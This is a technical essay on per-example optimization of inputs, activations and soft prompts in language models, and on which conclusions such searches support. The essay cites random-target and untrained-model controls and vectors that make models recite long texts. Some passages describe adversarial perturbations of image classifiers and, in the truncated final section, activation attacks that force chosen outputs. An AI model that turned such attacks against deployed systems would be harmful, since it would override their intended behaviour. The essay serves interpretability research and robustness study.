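# When per-example optimized interventions count as existence proofs and when they mislead

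## What it means to search for an intervention on each input

Per-example optimization is a technique for studying trained neural networks. A researcher picks an input and an output, then searches for a change that makes the network produce that output from that input. This change, called an intervention, may alter the vectors that enter the network, the numbers it computes along the way, or its weights. The search starts over for each new input. Researchers have applied the technique to language models and image generators, often to argue that the network already contained some knowledge or skill that ordinary use did not reveal.

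That argument is sometimes sound, but it fails when the search is free enough to produce any output, because the search can then add the answer to the network instead of extracting it. Telling the two cases apart requires both logic and counting.

### Frozen models and gradient search

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called its embedding, and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector at every token position, and these new vectors are the model's activations. In a transformer, the design most current language models use, the layers pass along a running vector called the residual stream. The final vector at the last position determines the probability of each possible next token. Under greedy decoding, the model adds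 the most probable token to the text and repeats the process. The model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how each layer transforms its input. Training sets the weights, and in a frozen model they stay fixed afterward while something else changes.

The vectors entering the first layer don't have to be embeddings of real tokens. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, placed freely adjustable vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of the text and learned their values while keeping the model frozen. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) ranks prompts made of real words as the least expressive, free vectors at the input as more expressive, and free vectors at every layer as the most expressive.

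A steering vector is added further along, to the activations. The term's meaning has changed since it was introduced. In *Harnessing the Latent Space*, Subramani (2026) recalls the original definition he and his colleagues gave: a vector steers toward a particular text only if the frozen model, with the vector injected, generates exactly that text by greedy decoding. Most researchers now use the term for a direction that pushes many different texts toward some attribute, such as a positive tone, rather than a vector specific to one text. A common method, described in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), subtracts the average activations of one group of examples from those of a contrasting group.

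Gradient search is the usual way to find a vector δ for a single text. It starts from arbitrary values of δ, runs the model with δ in place and computes a loss, −log p(target | input, δ), which falls toward zero as the probability of the target approaches one. The gradient of this loss measures how much it would change if each number in δ moved slightly. The search uses the gradient to adjust δ to lower the loss, then repeats these steps, often hundreds or thousands of times, without changing the model's weights. Because the loss includes the target, someone has to supply the answer before the search can begin.

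### The order of the quantifiers

Write M(x, δ) for the output of a frozen model on input x under intervention δ, and t(x) for the output the researcher wants. Two statements then look alike:

- For every x there is a δ such that M(x, δ) = t(x).
- There is a δ such that for every x, M(x, δ) = t(x).

Per-example optimization can support only the claim that each input has some intervention that works. It is a much stronger claim that a shared intervention exists, meaning one fixed change that works on many inputs, because different inputs may need different changes.

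Attacks on image classifiers are a real example of both. Early attacks ran a separate optimization for each image to find a faint pattern that changed the predicted label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, tested whether a single pattern would work on most images. They fitted one to 10,000 training images, changing no pixel value by more than 10, where the largest value in an image is typically around 250. On the classifier CaffeNet, the pattern changed the predicted label of 93.1% of the images used in the fitting and 93.3% of 50,000 other images. They called the result surprising, reasonably, because the success of the earlier attacks did not imply that a single pattern would work on most images.

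Often no single intervention works for every input. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a dataset of two examples that no shared soft prompt can fit on a one-layer transformer, however many vectors the prompt contains. The problem is usually milder with steering vectors. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) says many studies have found that one fixed steering strength gives poor results across diverse inputs.

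Amortized methods lie between the two statements. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, considers a family of problems, one for each input x, in which the task is to find the y that minimizes an objective f(y; x). Instead of solving each problem from scratch, an amortized method learns a function that maps x directly to a solution. The main advantage is speed. In one of Amos's examples, a learned function takes 0.4 milliseconds on a batch of 1,024 problems that take 8 seconds to solve from scratch. For interventions, the corresponding claim is that one learned rule g satisfies M(x, g(x)) = t(x) for every x. A shared intervention is the special case in which g returns the same δ for every x. If any such rule works, then each input has some δ that works.

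The claim would be empty if any rule counted, because a lookup table of separately optimized solutions is a rule, and it exists whenever the per-example searches succeed. An amortized result is informative because its rule is limited in size, comes from one set of inputs and works on others. Amos also distinguishes fully amortized methods, which don't use the objective after training, from semi-amortized methods, which still use it for each new problem. If the objective contains the correct answer, as the loss above does, a semi-amortized method receives that answer every time, so its successes deserve no more credit than those of a fresh search.

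### Five conclusions from one success

Suppose a frozen model continues "The capital of Burkina Faso is" with the wrong city. A researcher runs a gradient search, finds a vector, adds it at layer 12, and the model now prints "Ouagadougou". People draw at least five different conclusions from a success like this:

- Reachability: some vector of this kind makes the model print "Ouagadougou" after this input.
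- Stored information: the model's weights hold the fact that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso.
- Computation: with the vector in place, the model gets from the words "Burkina Faso" to the name of the capital.
- Location: the fact sits at layer 12, where the vector went in.
- Ordinary use: some normal prompt, made of real words, would have produced the same output.

A successful search shows only that an output is reachable, meaning that at least one intervention produces it, and a single example is enough to prove this. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) borrows the idea from control theory and defines a model's reachable set as all the outputs that some prompt can steer the model to produce. Knowing that an output is in this set tells us little about whether the model would otherwise favor it. For example, the paper found that some of the tokens a model ranked least likely to come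 next became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

The model could have succeeded because it stores the information, or because the vector carries the city's name, which the search had from the start. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Progressive Cramming*, from work on packing long texts into single vectors, that perfect reconstruction can come from brittle steering that encodes nothing transferable. Storing the fact also doesn't guarantee that the model can compute the answer, since it might complete "Ouagadougou is the capital of" correctly and still be unable to go from the country to the city. Keeping the vector and changing the country tests for this ability. If the model answers "Accra" for Ghana, the vector has switched on a way of looking up capitals. This is a latent capability, meaning something the model can compute or recall from its training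 but doesn't by default. If the model prints "Ouagadougou" for Ghana too, the vector supplied the answer.

We can't infer from the vector's success at layer 12 that the relevant process is located there, because whatever enters the residual stream at layer 12 also reaches later layers. The vector may work by setting off a process at layer 20, or by overriding the result of one at layer 5.

Free vectors can do things that ordinary prompts cannot. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, showed this in a setting small enough to check every prompt. They trained small networks to predict flips of coins with various biases, then looked for a six-token prompt that would specialize a network to a coin with bias 0.2. None of the 64 possible prompts made the predictions optimal, but six free vectors did. Large models show a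 similar gap. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) trained a soft prompt that closed 86.8% of the distance between a student model's next-token probabilities and its teacher's. The prompt seemed mainly to make the student check its intermediate results, yet written instructions in the same position closed at most 2.1% of the distance.

### How many tokens one vector can specify

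Whether a vector could have carried the answer is partly a question of size. The capacity of an intervention is the amount of arbitrary information, in bits, that it can carry into the output, and a counting argument puts a ceiling on it. A vector of d numbers stored at b bits each can take at most 2^(d·b) different values. With the rest of the input fixed and greedy decoding, each value leads to one continuation. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^L texts of length L. For every one of those texts to have a vector of its own, V^L must not exceed 2^(d·b), and taking logarithms gives

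L ≤ d·b / log2(V)

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) calculate the bound for an input vector of the size used in a small Llama model, with d = 2,048, b = 16 and V = 128,256. The vector holds 2,048 × 16 = 32,768 bits and each token takes log2(128,256) ≈ 16.97 bits, so the limit is about 1,931 tokens for arbitrary text. A predictable passage can be longer because the model can predict part of it without the vector.

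Picking one capital out of roughly 200 takes less than 8 bits, so in principle the vector could hold the answer about four thousand times over. Real models use that capacity far less efficiently. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) reports that it took 16 to 25 bits of control to determine each bit of output. Even at 25 to one, the vector would still have about 1,300 usable bits, and the target in most question-answering experiments is a word, a number or a letter from A to D. For targets that short, capacity hardly ever rules out that the intervention carried the answer.

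### A linear example

The effect of sharing an intervention is easiest to see in a model simple enough to solve by hand. Let each input i need m output numbers, and let the model compute them as

y_i = W_i δ + c_i

Here δ is a list of d free numbers, W_i is an m × d table of random numbers, and c_i is the model's output with no intervention. Requiring the output to equal the target t_i gives m linear equations, W_i δ = t_i − c_i. A single δ that works for n inputs must satisfy n·m equations in d unknowns. Because the tables are random, the equations are independent when n·m ≤ d (except with probability zero), so a solution exists for any targets. When n·m > d, a solution exists only if the targets fall in a d-dimensional slice of an n·m-dimensional space, and targets chosen without regard to the model never do.

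In this example, d = 8 and m = 2. The last column below gives the average share of a random target's squared length that the best possible δ can reproduce.

| Inputs sharing one δ | Equations | Free numbers | Share of a random target reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 100% |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| 100 | 200 | 8 | 4% |

For any four inputs, some δ fits them all, so fitting four is no evidence about the model. Fitting a hundred would be strong evidence, because the eight numbers in δ cannot satisfy 200 unrelated constraints, two for each input. A success would mean that some structure in the model already linked the hundred correct outputs. Fort's law for activation attacks has the same form, since it divides the reach of a perturbation by the number of contexts that share it.

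Per-example optimization always corresponds to the first row of the table. A researcher who runs a hundred separate searches has 800 free numbers for 200 equations, and each search has six more unknowns than equations, so success on all hundred inputs is no better evidence of knowledge than success on one. An amortized rule can have the same problem at a larger scale. If the rule computes δ as a linear function of ten features of the input, it has 80 adjustable numbers and can fit any 40 inputs.

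A search is overparameterized, in the sense used here, when it has at least as many free parameters as there are independent conditions for success, so that it would succeed whatever the targets were. In a real network, a parameter count is not enough to establish this, because the equations are nonlinear, limits on the size of δ reduce its freedom without changing d, and no shared soft prompt of any length succeeds on the two-example dataset mentioned earlier. Researchers therefore have to measure a search's flexibility by experiment.

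### Three controls

The random-target control repeats the search with the same model, inputs, number of free values and amount of computation, but searches for meaningless outputs. If the search produces these as often as it produces the correct answers, its success with the correct answers is no evidence that the model already encoded them.

A well-known earlier example comes from research on how networks generalize. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave a random label to each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR10, which has ten classes. A network with about 1.65 million weights, trained without the usual safeguards against overfitting, learned to reproduce all of the random labels. On new images it scored 9.78%, which is chance. When trained the same way on the true labels, the network also scored 100% on the training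 images, but it scored 85.75% on new ones. Their explanation for linear models uses the same arithmetic as the toy example. A model can fit any labeling if it has at least as many free weights as data points and the data points are linearly independent. They also found that random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor, so even an easy search may be a poor sign of knowledge.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, brought the method to the study of activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. High accuracy may mean that the property is there, or that the probe has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang's control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word occurs, which a probe can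 get right only by memorizing. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, they found:

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost level on the real task, but the second would have done nearly as well on nonsense.

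*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unnatural because their random tags require "love" to be always a noun or always a verb, and that the ideal solution is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe built from a trained prompt scored 74.48% on random tags, and questioned whether the probe alone produced such a score, since the model's own representations may help. The same concern applies to per-example searches, where a trained model might reach a meaningless target by using a real skill, such as copying. A random target should also preserve every shortcut the researcher suspects and remove only the knowledge in question. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether transplanting an activation from a chain of reasoning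 will correct an answer. Because an activation's position in the chain can help predict the result, one of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the layers tested outperformed this control.

Success often comes partly from the optimized intervention and partly from what the model has learned. Subramani's steering vectors made a frozen language model reproduce random sequences of up to 28 tokens almost perfectly, so the vectors could carry arbitrary content. Real sentences were much easier to recover than random sequences of similar length, and that difference reflects what the model had learned about language.

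The untrained-model control runs the search on a network with the same design but random weights. It catches cases in which the architecture and the free vectors can produce the result without training. Genewein and colleagues found that a soft prompt of six vectors could turn a transformer with random weights into a nearly optimal predictor of coin flips, although its performance fell quickly beyond the 50 flips used in tuning. The same method did very little for an untrained LSTM, an older kind of network, so a result for one architecture may not hold for another. Even if the search fails on the untrained network, training may have made the model easier to push toward any target, including nonsense, so the random-target control is also needed.

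In a held-out test the intervention faces inputs or facts that the search never saw. It was the only measurement that separated Zhang and colleagues' two networks, which had identical training scores. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn the comparison into a number of bits. As a model trains, they add up the cost of encoding each label with the model's prediction just before it learns from that example, then subtract what the same number of new labels would cost the finished model:

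EDL = Σ loss on example i before learning from it − n × (average loss on new examples)

If labels are random and all K options are equally likely, each label takes about log2(K) bits to encode before training, and a new label takes about as many after training. The difference is close to zero even if the model has memorized the whole training set.

This test is hard to apply to per-example searches, because the researcher discards each intervention before moving on to the next input. But the researcher can usually still hold something out. For example, they can try the vector that produced "Ouagadougou" on a rewording of the question, a question about Burkina Faso that never names the capital, or the same sentence about Ghana.

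## Vectors fitted to a single text

A city's name takes so few bits that almost any vector could encode it. A sentence or a chapter takes many more, and at some length the text must exceed the vector's capacity. Fitting one vector to one text is therefore a way to measure how much of an output comes from the vector and how much from the frozen model.

### One vector per sentence in GPT-2

In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) hypothesized that the information needed to steer a model to a target sentence is already in the model and only has to be extracted. They used the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million weights, 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings information from earlier positions into each position, and a feed-forward step, which processes each position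 separately.

For each sentence, they ran a gradient search of up to 500 steps for a vector to add to the activations at a chosen place. They then gave the model the vector and a start marker and let it decode greedily until it stopped by itself. The sentences came from films, books, news and Wikipedia and were up to 128 words long. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with the original sentence in runs of up to four words and reaches 100 for an exact match.

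| Where the vector went in | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 34.0 |
| Layer 6, after attention | 100 |
| Layer 7, after the feed-forward step | 100 |
| Just before the output head | 6.7 |

These scores are for a vector added at every position. Adding it only at the first position of layer 6 still gave 99.8.

The output head, the final step, turns the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A fixed vector added there changes each token's score by the same amount at every position, so it can favor certain words but can't put them in order. In the middle of the network, five or six further layers can turn the same 768 numbers into a sequence. The bound from counting bits is identical in all four rows, so the differences between rows must come from the rest of the model. They show that the later layers help turn the vector into the sentence, but not whether the sentence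 was already in the model.

The effect of the vector's size is harder to reconcile with extraction. Subramani and colleagues reduced the number of free parameters by passing a smaller vector through a fixed random projection. BLEU was 43 with 192 parameters, 83 with 384, 94 with 576 and 100 with 768, and the smaller vectors did worst on long sentences. An index into a store of sentences would need the same number of bits however long the sentences were, whereas a vector that encodes the sentence itself would need more bits for a longer one. The full vector was also large enough to do this. Subramani and colleagues estimate that a 128-word sentence takes 896 bytes as plain text and the full vector takes 1,536.

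They ran two controls to test for plain memorization. In one, they shuffled the tokens of 64 book sentences, and in the other, they replaced those tokens with ones drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. Recovery was best for the real sentences, worse for the shuffled ones and worst for the random tokens. They concluded that the vectors don't simply memorize a sequence and that the language model contributes to recovery.

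The model contributes, but the gap between English and random tokens doesn't establish that it stored the sentences. Suppose GPT-2 needs an average of 5 bits to determine the next token of an English sentence. A 20-token sentence then takes 100 bits, while 20 random tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 take over 300, at nearly 16 bits each. A vector would therefore do better on English even if it carried every missing bit itself and left only the predictable part to the model. Since the gap would appear whether or not the model stored the sentences, a control that separates the two explanations has to compare texts that need the same number of bits, whatever their length.

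Arithmetic on the vectors gives a better argument for their hypothesis. They averaged the vectors of 100 positive sentences from Yelp reviews, subtracted the average for 100 negative ones, and added multiples of the difference to vectors for new sentences. A large enough multiple changed "the desserts were very bland" to "the desserts were very tasty." No vector had been optimized to produce the second sentence, so the model must have learned in training to link the shifted vector to a fitting word. The method was erratic, though. One positive sentence about taste first turned into a loop of the word "bitter," and random vectors drawn to resemble the fitted ones produced a full sentence only 5 times out of 24.

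### Separating the vector's share from the model's

Kuratov and colleagues supplied the comparison in bits. They put a free vector, which they call [mem], in front of a text t₁, …, t_N. The frozen model processes the vector and the text together and predicts the next token at each position. The search adjusts the vector m to lower the loss

L(m) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | m, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

and stops when the model's top prediction is right everywhere, or after 5,000 steps. Long texts on the larger models took 10 to 20 minutes each on one A100 processor.

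Their headline measure is the longest text on which at least 99% of the predictions are right. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, that was 1,568 tokens, or more than a thousand words. The figure mixes two contributions, because the model would have guessed many of those tokens without any vector. Two further measures separate them. Token gain is the number of tokens the model predicts correctly with the vector minus the number it predicts correctly without it. Information gain makes the same comparison in bits:

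information gain = H(text) − H(text | vector)

Here H is the sum of −log2 p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. A token that has probability 1/8 without the vector contributes 3 bits. If the vector raises that probability to nearly 1, the token's contribution falls to nearly zero and the information gain rises by about 3 bits. A token that already had a probability near 1 adds almost nothing to the gain.

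The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Text | Longest text (tokens) | Token gain | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old books | 1,568 | 1,094 | 4,866 |
| Fan fiction published after October 2024 | 1,568 | 1,072 | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 | 623 | 4,541 |

A vector can fit twice as many tokens of prose as of random words, but it removes about the same total number of bits from each, roughly 3 per token of prose and 6 per token of random words. Kuratov and colleagues found the same pattern across models. In each model, a vector has a capacity of C bits, and a text fits if H(text) is below C. If a text exceeds that capacity, the vector still removes about C bits and the rest remain as errors. If a kind of text averages h bits per token, the longest one that fits has about C/h tokens.

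Token gain excludes the tokens that the model would have predicted unaided. For prose, subtracting 1,094 from 1,568 puts these at about 470 tokens, or 30%. This is only an estimate, because 1,094 is an average and 1,568 is a maximum. The same subtraction for random words gives 169 tokens. Little is predictable in random word lists beyond the endings of words that split into several tokens.

Comparing fan fiction with old books tests whether the vectors rely on memorized text. The books are likely to be in the models' training data, while the fan fiction appeared after the models did. If the vectors worked by retrieving memorized passages, the books should have been easier to reproduce, but they weren't. The model contributes a general ability to predict English, and the vector supplies the particular text. Vectors can supply random words too, much as soft prompts can draw random strings from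 a model after unlearning.

Capacity also grows with the number of trainable values. Using 16 vectors instead of one raised the capacity of the smaller Llama-3.2-1B from 512 tokens to 7,168, slightly less than proportional growth. A single vector for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total, so it uses about 13 bits for each bit of information gain. Fort found a similar ratio, 16 to 25, for attacks on activations.

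Training affects how much text a fitted vector can make a model reproduce, even though it doesn't supply the text. Pythia-1.4B, an older model, takes input vectors of the same size as Llama-3.2-1B, but its limit on random words was 139 tokens, compared with 316 for Llama. Kuratov and colleagues attribute such differences to the quality of training. Comparing two models by how often a search succeeds therefore risks mistaking a larger capacity for more knowledge.

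### Per-text search against trained encoders

An encoder is the amortized counterpart of these searches. It is a network trained to represent any text with a few vectors in a single pass. Kuratov and colleagues estimate that encoders can fit at most about 10 tokens into each vector without loss, while their own search fitted about 1,500. One encoder they discuss compresses text 480 to 1, but with a substantial loss of quality.

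These ratios measure tokens per vector, so they are a poor guide to storage savings. The vector that reproduces 1,568 tokens takes up more disk space than the text. A conventional compressor guided by the small language model Pythia-160M shrinks the same kind of books almost sevenfold.

Searching for vectors that reproduce a text gives a fair existence proof for compression, because an encoder also receives the text it has to reproduce. In question answering, a search that uses the correct answer has an unfair advantage over a method that doesn't have it. The compression search shows that vectors that reproduce 1,500 tokens exist, but encoders don't produce them. Kuratov and colleagues take this gap as a sign that there is much room for better model design.

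Part of the gap may come from a difference in computation. An encoder makes one pass over the text, while the search makes up to 5,000 passes through the decoding model and uses a gradient each time. More training or a few refinement steps might narrow the gap.

The good vectors may also follow no pattern an encoder could learn. When Kuratov and colleagues repeated the search on the same 64-token text from different random starts, they got vectors scattered across the space, often no closer together than vectors for different texts. Points on the straight line between two solutions gave errors in every case they examined. In GPT-2's middle layers, however, Subramani and colleagues found that eight vectors for the same sentence clustered together, and that their average recovered the sentence almost perfectly, with a BLEU of 99.4. The two experiments differ in the place of injection, the length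 of the text and the model, so the difficulty may depend on any of these.

Many encoders are designed to produce vectors that a model can use to answer questions or follow instructions. This is harder than the search's task, which is only to find vectors that let the model reproduce the tokens. A ratio of 1,500 to 1 is a fair target for those encoders only if the model can use the vectors found by search in the same way.

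### Teacher forcing and the last 1%

A vector that meets the 99% threshold may still fail to reproduce its text in free generation. The loss above and the accuracy figures in the table both use teacher forcing, which conditions each prediction on the correct earlier tokens, whatever the model would have written itself. In free generation, the model continues from its own output. After one wrong token, it is continuing a text that the vector was not fitted to, and the remaining predictions can all go wrong.

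Even if errors were independent, with each token having a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of getting all 1,568 tokens right would be 0.99^1568, or about one in seven million. The first error would come after about 100 tokens on average.

In practice the errors come much sooner. Tarasov and colleagues fitted vectors to 50 texts of 1,568 tokens and stopped at about 99% accuracy. In free generation, Llama-3.1-8B then matched only 0.4% of the tokens, because it got the first and second tokens wrong in every text. Those positions are probably the hardest because the model has little or no earlier text to predict from, and two mistakes add little to a loss summed over 1,568 tokens.

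Their remedy, progressive cramming, builds up the target one token at a time. The search fits a vector to the first token, then adds the second and continues from the same vector until the model predicts both correctly, and it repeats this for each later token. It stops when it can't fit a new token within 1,000 steps or when it has taken 10,000 steps on the text in total. Llama-3.1-8B reached 1,438 tokens on average, with every prediction correct under teacher forcing. The long texts in the earlier work were therefore not an artifact of the lenient threshold.

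Fitted vectors can still fail in free generation. Tarasov and colleagues report 100% in their main comparison, but their appendix gives only 68% to 70% for Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-1.4B with ordinary decoding. The search stops as soon as the correct token scores slightly higher than its nearest rival. Rounding differs slightly between processing a whole text at once and generating it token by token, and this can reverse such a small lead. Tarasov and colleagues recommend generating with the same numerical procedure as in the search. Alternatively, the search can require a clear lead for each token, but this reduces capacity. The Llama-3.1-8B vectors that reached 100% this way held 700 tokens or fewer, unless the search also used a low-dimensional form of the vector.

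When tokens were added one at a time, those to which the frozen model assigned lower probability tended to take more optimization steps to fit, with rank correlations between 0.44 and 0.59 in four models. Comparing the number of steps two targets need in the same model therefore gives some information about what that model can predict. An ordinary forward pass without any vector measures this directly and with far less compute.

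### What a fitted vector does to other tasks

Tarasov and colleagues fitted a separate vector to the text of each question in two multiple-choice tests, then placed the vector in front of that text. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and from 63.5% to 43.3% on ARC-Easy, which has school science questions. Guessing gives 25% on both. The scores with the vector were nearly the same when they counted only the questions whose text the vector reproduced perfectly, so reconstruction errors didn't cause the drop. If the vectors had held the text in a form the model could use, adding them would have been redundant and mostly harmless.

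A control on MMLU, a broad exam on which the model had to write out its answers after five worked examples, shows that the fitting itself does the harm:

| Vector placed in front, Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU accuracy | Answers in a readable form |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 100% |
| Random | 62.7% | 100% |
| Fitted to the worked examples | 48.1% | 100% |
| Fitted to the examples and the question | 0% | 0% |

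The random vector was just as foreign to the model as the fitted ones, yet it lowered the score by only half a percentage point. The score of zero in the last row may overstate the damage to the model's abilities, because the search fitted that vector to make the model recite the exam prompt, and a model that starts reciting gives no answer.

The vectors preserved some content that helped the model choose answers, but much less than the text provides. When a vector replaced the text entirely in SmolLM2-1.7B, a smaller open model, HellaSwag accuracy was 34.6%, compared with 52.4% with the text.

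Tarasov and colleagues then looked for the layers through which the vector disrupts other tasks. Attention to the vector from later positions is heaviest in the late layers, reaching 20% to 60% of the total in some. The researchers blocked this attention in chosen layers. Blocking it in the first several layers brought HellaSwag accuracy back to normal but also destroyed the reconstruction. Blocking it from the last layer backward had little effect on either result until the block reached the early layers. The vector thus reproduces its text and disrupts other tasks through the same early layers, and the amount of attention it receives is a poor guide to its effect.

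### New texts, shallow models and random layers

A vector fitted to one text can't itself face a held-out test on another, but part of the fitting can. Tarasov and colleagues wrote the vector as

e = Wz + b

where z has 256 free numbers, and W and b turn them into a full vector of 2,048 numbers for SmolLM2-1.7B. With a separate W, b and z for each text, the model reproduced 957 tokens on average. With one W and b for 50 texts and a separate z for each, it reproduced 742. That looked like a shared code, in which every text needs only its own 256 coordinates. But when they froze W and b and fitted z to 50 new texts, the average fell to 8.7 tokens.

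The collapse is less surprising given the number of free parameters. W and b together have about 526,000, or some 10,500 for each of the 50 texts, five times as many as an unrestricted vector has. The shared basis could therefore have stored material specific to those texts, and the 742 tokens couldn't show whether it had.

Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the useful directions are specific to each text. They also suggest that good vectors are so widespread that even a random 256-dimensional slice of the space would contain some, but the result fits poorly with this. Using a frozen random W would have tested the suggestion and provided a baseline for the 8.7 tokens. Subramani and colleagues did use frozen random projections in GPT-2's middle layers and recovered much of each sentence with 384 numbers, but their sentences were far shorter.

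Experiments on damaged models show how little the frozen model has to know. Tarasov and colleagues kept only the first few layers of several models, trained each briefly on ordinary text to repair the cut, and repeated the searches:

| Model | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 184 | 400 | not run | 1,438 |
| Qwen3-8B | 119 | 180 | 304 | 625 | 774 |
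| SmolLM2-1.7B | 50 | 241 | 404 | 455 | 335 |

Each entry gives the average number of tokens reproduced exactly. A single layer of Llama can reproduce 97 tokens of a book, which is longer than most of the answers in any question-answering experiment. More layers generally help, and the researchers suggest that the layers unpack a code whose storage depends on the model's width. But in SmolLM2, eight repaired layers reproduce more tokens than all 24 original layers.

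They also ran something close to an untrained-model control. Starting from the full SmolLM2-1.7B, they randomized the weights of all its transformer layers and kept only the trained input embeddings and output head. The model still reproduced 148 tokens, compared with 335 before. When they randomized the output head instead, it reproduced only 34. So training the transformer layers more than doubled the number of tokens the model could reproduce, but it could reproduce nearly half as many without that training.

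This control also shows that information gain can't rank models whose starting points differ widely, because it measures improvement over each model's own starting point. The model with random layers reproduced fewer than half as many tokens as the trained model, yet its information gain was 4,396 bits, against 1,208 for the trained model. The random-layer model's gain works out to about 30 bits per token, more than it takes to pick a token from the vocabulary. Its predictions without the vector were so bad that just undoing them produced a large gain.

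A milder form of the problem could affect the random-word results of Kuratov and colleagues. Some of each vector's gain may come from preparing the model for lists of unrelated words in general, which one vector shared across all the lists could also do. Fitting a shared vector first, then measuring how much each text's own vector improves on it, would isolate the gain specific to that text.

### Hundreds of tokens in one pass

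In all these experiments the model still works through the text in order, and each token helps it predict the next. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, removed that help. They fit two free vectors, e and m, which they call proto-tokens, and feed the frozen model one copy of e followed by copies of m:

e, m, m, …, m

The model processes this input once, and its prediction at position i must be the i-th token of the text. It receives none of the text's tokens, either from the researchers or from its own output, so teacher forcing can't inflate the score. Llama-3.1-8B produced 724 tokens of prose this way with at least 99% accuracy. Mezentsev and Oseledets call this a surprising and underexplored capability of language models.

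They found that two vectors were essential. With copies of a single vector, accuracy on Llama-3.2-1B was 45% for texts of two tokens and 1% for texts of 256. They suggest that one vector may carry the content while the other serves a structural purpose, perhaps absorbing spare attention.

The failure of a single vector has a simpler explanation in Llama's design. Position affects only the weights that attention gives to the earlier inputs, and those weights always add up to one. If all the inputs are identical, every weighted average of them is identical too, and so is everything the later layers compute from it. The model therefore has to predict the same token at every position, whatever it learned in training. Putting a different vector at the front allows the predictions to differ, because the balance between e and m can now vary along the sequence. The contrast between one vector and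 two thus follows largely from the arithmetic of attention, rather than from what the model can do.

The random-target control counts against a strong reading of "capability." With both vectors fitted separately to each text, Llama-3.1-8B produced 512 tokens of random words:

| Method, Llama-3.1-8B | Prose | Random words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector, token by token | 1,568 | 792 | 2.0 |
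| Two vectors, one pass | 724 | 512 | 1.4 |

The advantage of prose shrinks when the model can't use one token to predict the next, as expected if such prediction supplied much of the earlier advantage. Familiarity with the text made no difference, since the limit was 724 tokens for old books, recent fan fiction and the model's own output. Mezentsev and Oseledets infer from the remaining advantage that the vectors don't store tokens directly, but they also say in their conclusions that the process may rely mostly on low-level token patterns. They didn't repeat the search on a model with random weights, which would show how much of the 724-token limit depends on training.

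They tested whether texts could share a vector by fitting one m for 256 texts of 256 tokens each, with a separate e for each text. Accuracy was close to 100% when they took the best of ten random starts for each text, and 83% when they averaged over starts. So m need not hold anything specific to one text. But all 256 texts were used in the fitting, and each kept its own e, so the experiment doesn't show that m would work for a new text, let alone that the model could produce that text without a fresh search.

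Mezentsev and Oseledets acknowledge that, in the worst case, the vectors may directly encode the target tokens, so that the text is fully composed before the model runs. They describe the result as a quirk with no immediate practical use. They have proved that a model can be made to output hundreds of chosen tokens in one pass, but not that it has a capability in the everyday sense, which would let someone obtain a text they don't already have.

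They also have some evidence against the worst case. They took 50 passages from books, had a model write ten continuations of each, and fitted a vector to each continuation without the passage. Vectors for continuations of the same passage were closer together than vectors for continuations of different passages, even when the pairs of texts were equally similar in wording or in meaning. The vectors seem to reflect something about a text's original context, although the similarity measures may have missed resemblances that the model responds to.

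If the context does leave such a trace, a network might learn to predict the vector from the context. *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* (2026) proposes a design in which a separate model would predict the proto-tokens from the preceding text, and the frozen model would turn them into a continuation, such as the answer to a question. Unlike the searches in these experiments, the predictor would have to choose its vectors without seeing the answer.

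## Activations altered to force a chosen output

Kuratov and colleagues put a free vector in front of a text. An attacker can instead keep an ordinary text as input and alter the vectors the model computes from it. Fort described such attacks in 2023, and the published version of that work, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (2025), measures how much output they can control and gives a formula for it.

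### Random contexts and random targets

Fort draws a context of s tokens and a target of t tokens at random from the vocabulary. The embedding layer turns the context into s vectors. Fort then adds an unconstrained perturbation to the first a vectors and optimizes it for 300 gradient steps to lower the average loss on the target, with teacher forcing.

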